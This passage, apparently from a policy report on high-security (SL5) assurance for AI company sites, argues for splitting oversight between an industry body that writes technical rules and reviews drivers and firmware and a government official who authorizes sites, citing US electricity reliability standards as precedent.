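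An industry body could hire specialists at market salaries, revise its rules whenever the hardware changed, and accredit sites in several countries without waiting for each government. Since AI companies buy many of the same GPUs, one review of a driver could serve all of them. But the body's members would set rules for themselves, and they might not vote to suspend a company that helped fund it. Auditors found that the electricity industry's own cybersecurity standards did not fully cover recognised good practice.

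SL5 assurance would probably work best if divided between an industry body and a government official. The industry body could write the technical rules and run the shared reviews of drivers and firmware, where speed and specialist knowledge matter most. The official would authorize each site, control changes to its boundary, send in the attack teams and be able to withdraw approval.

The US electricity industry arrived at a similar division. Its reliability council at first used voluntary standards, which some companies did not fully follow. After a series of blackouts, including the country's largest, in 2003, Congress made the standards enforceable in 2005. The industry still drafts them, and a federal commission approves them.
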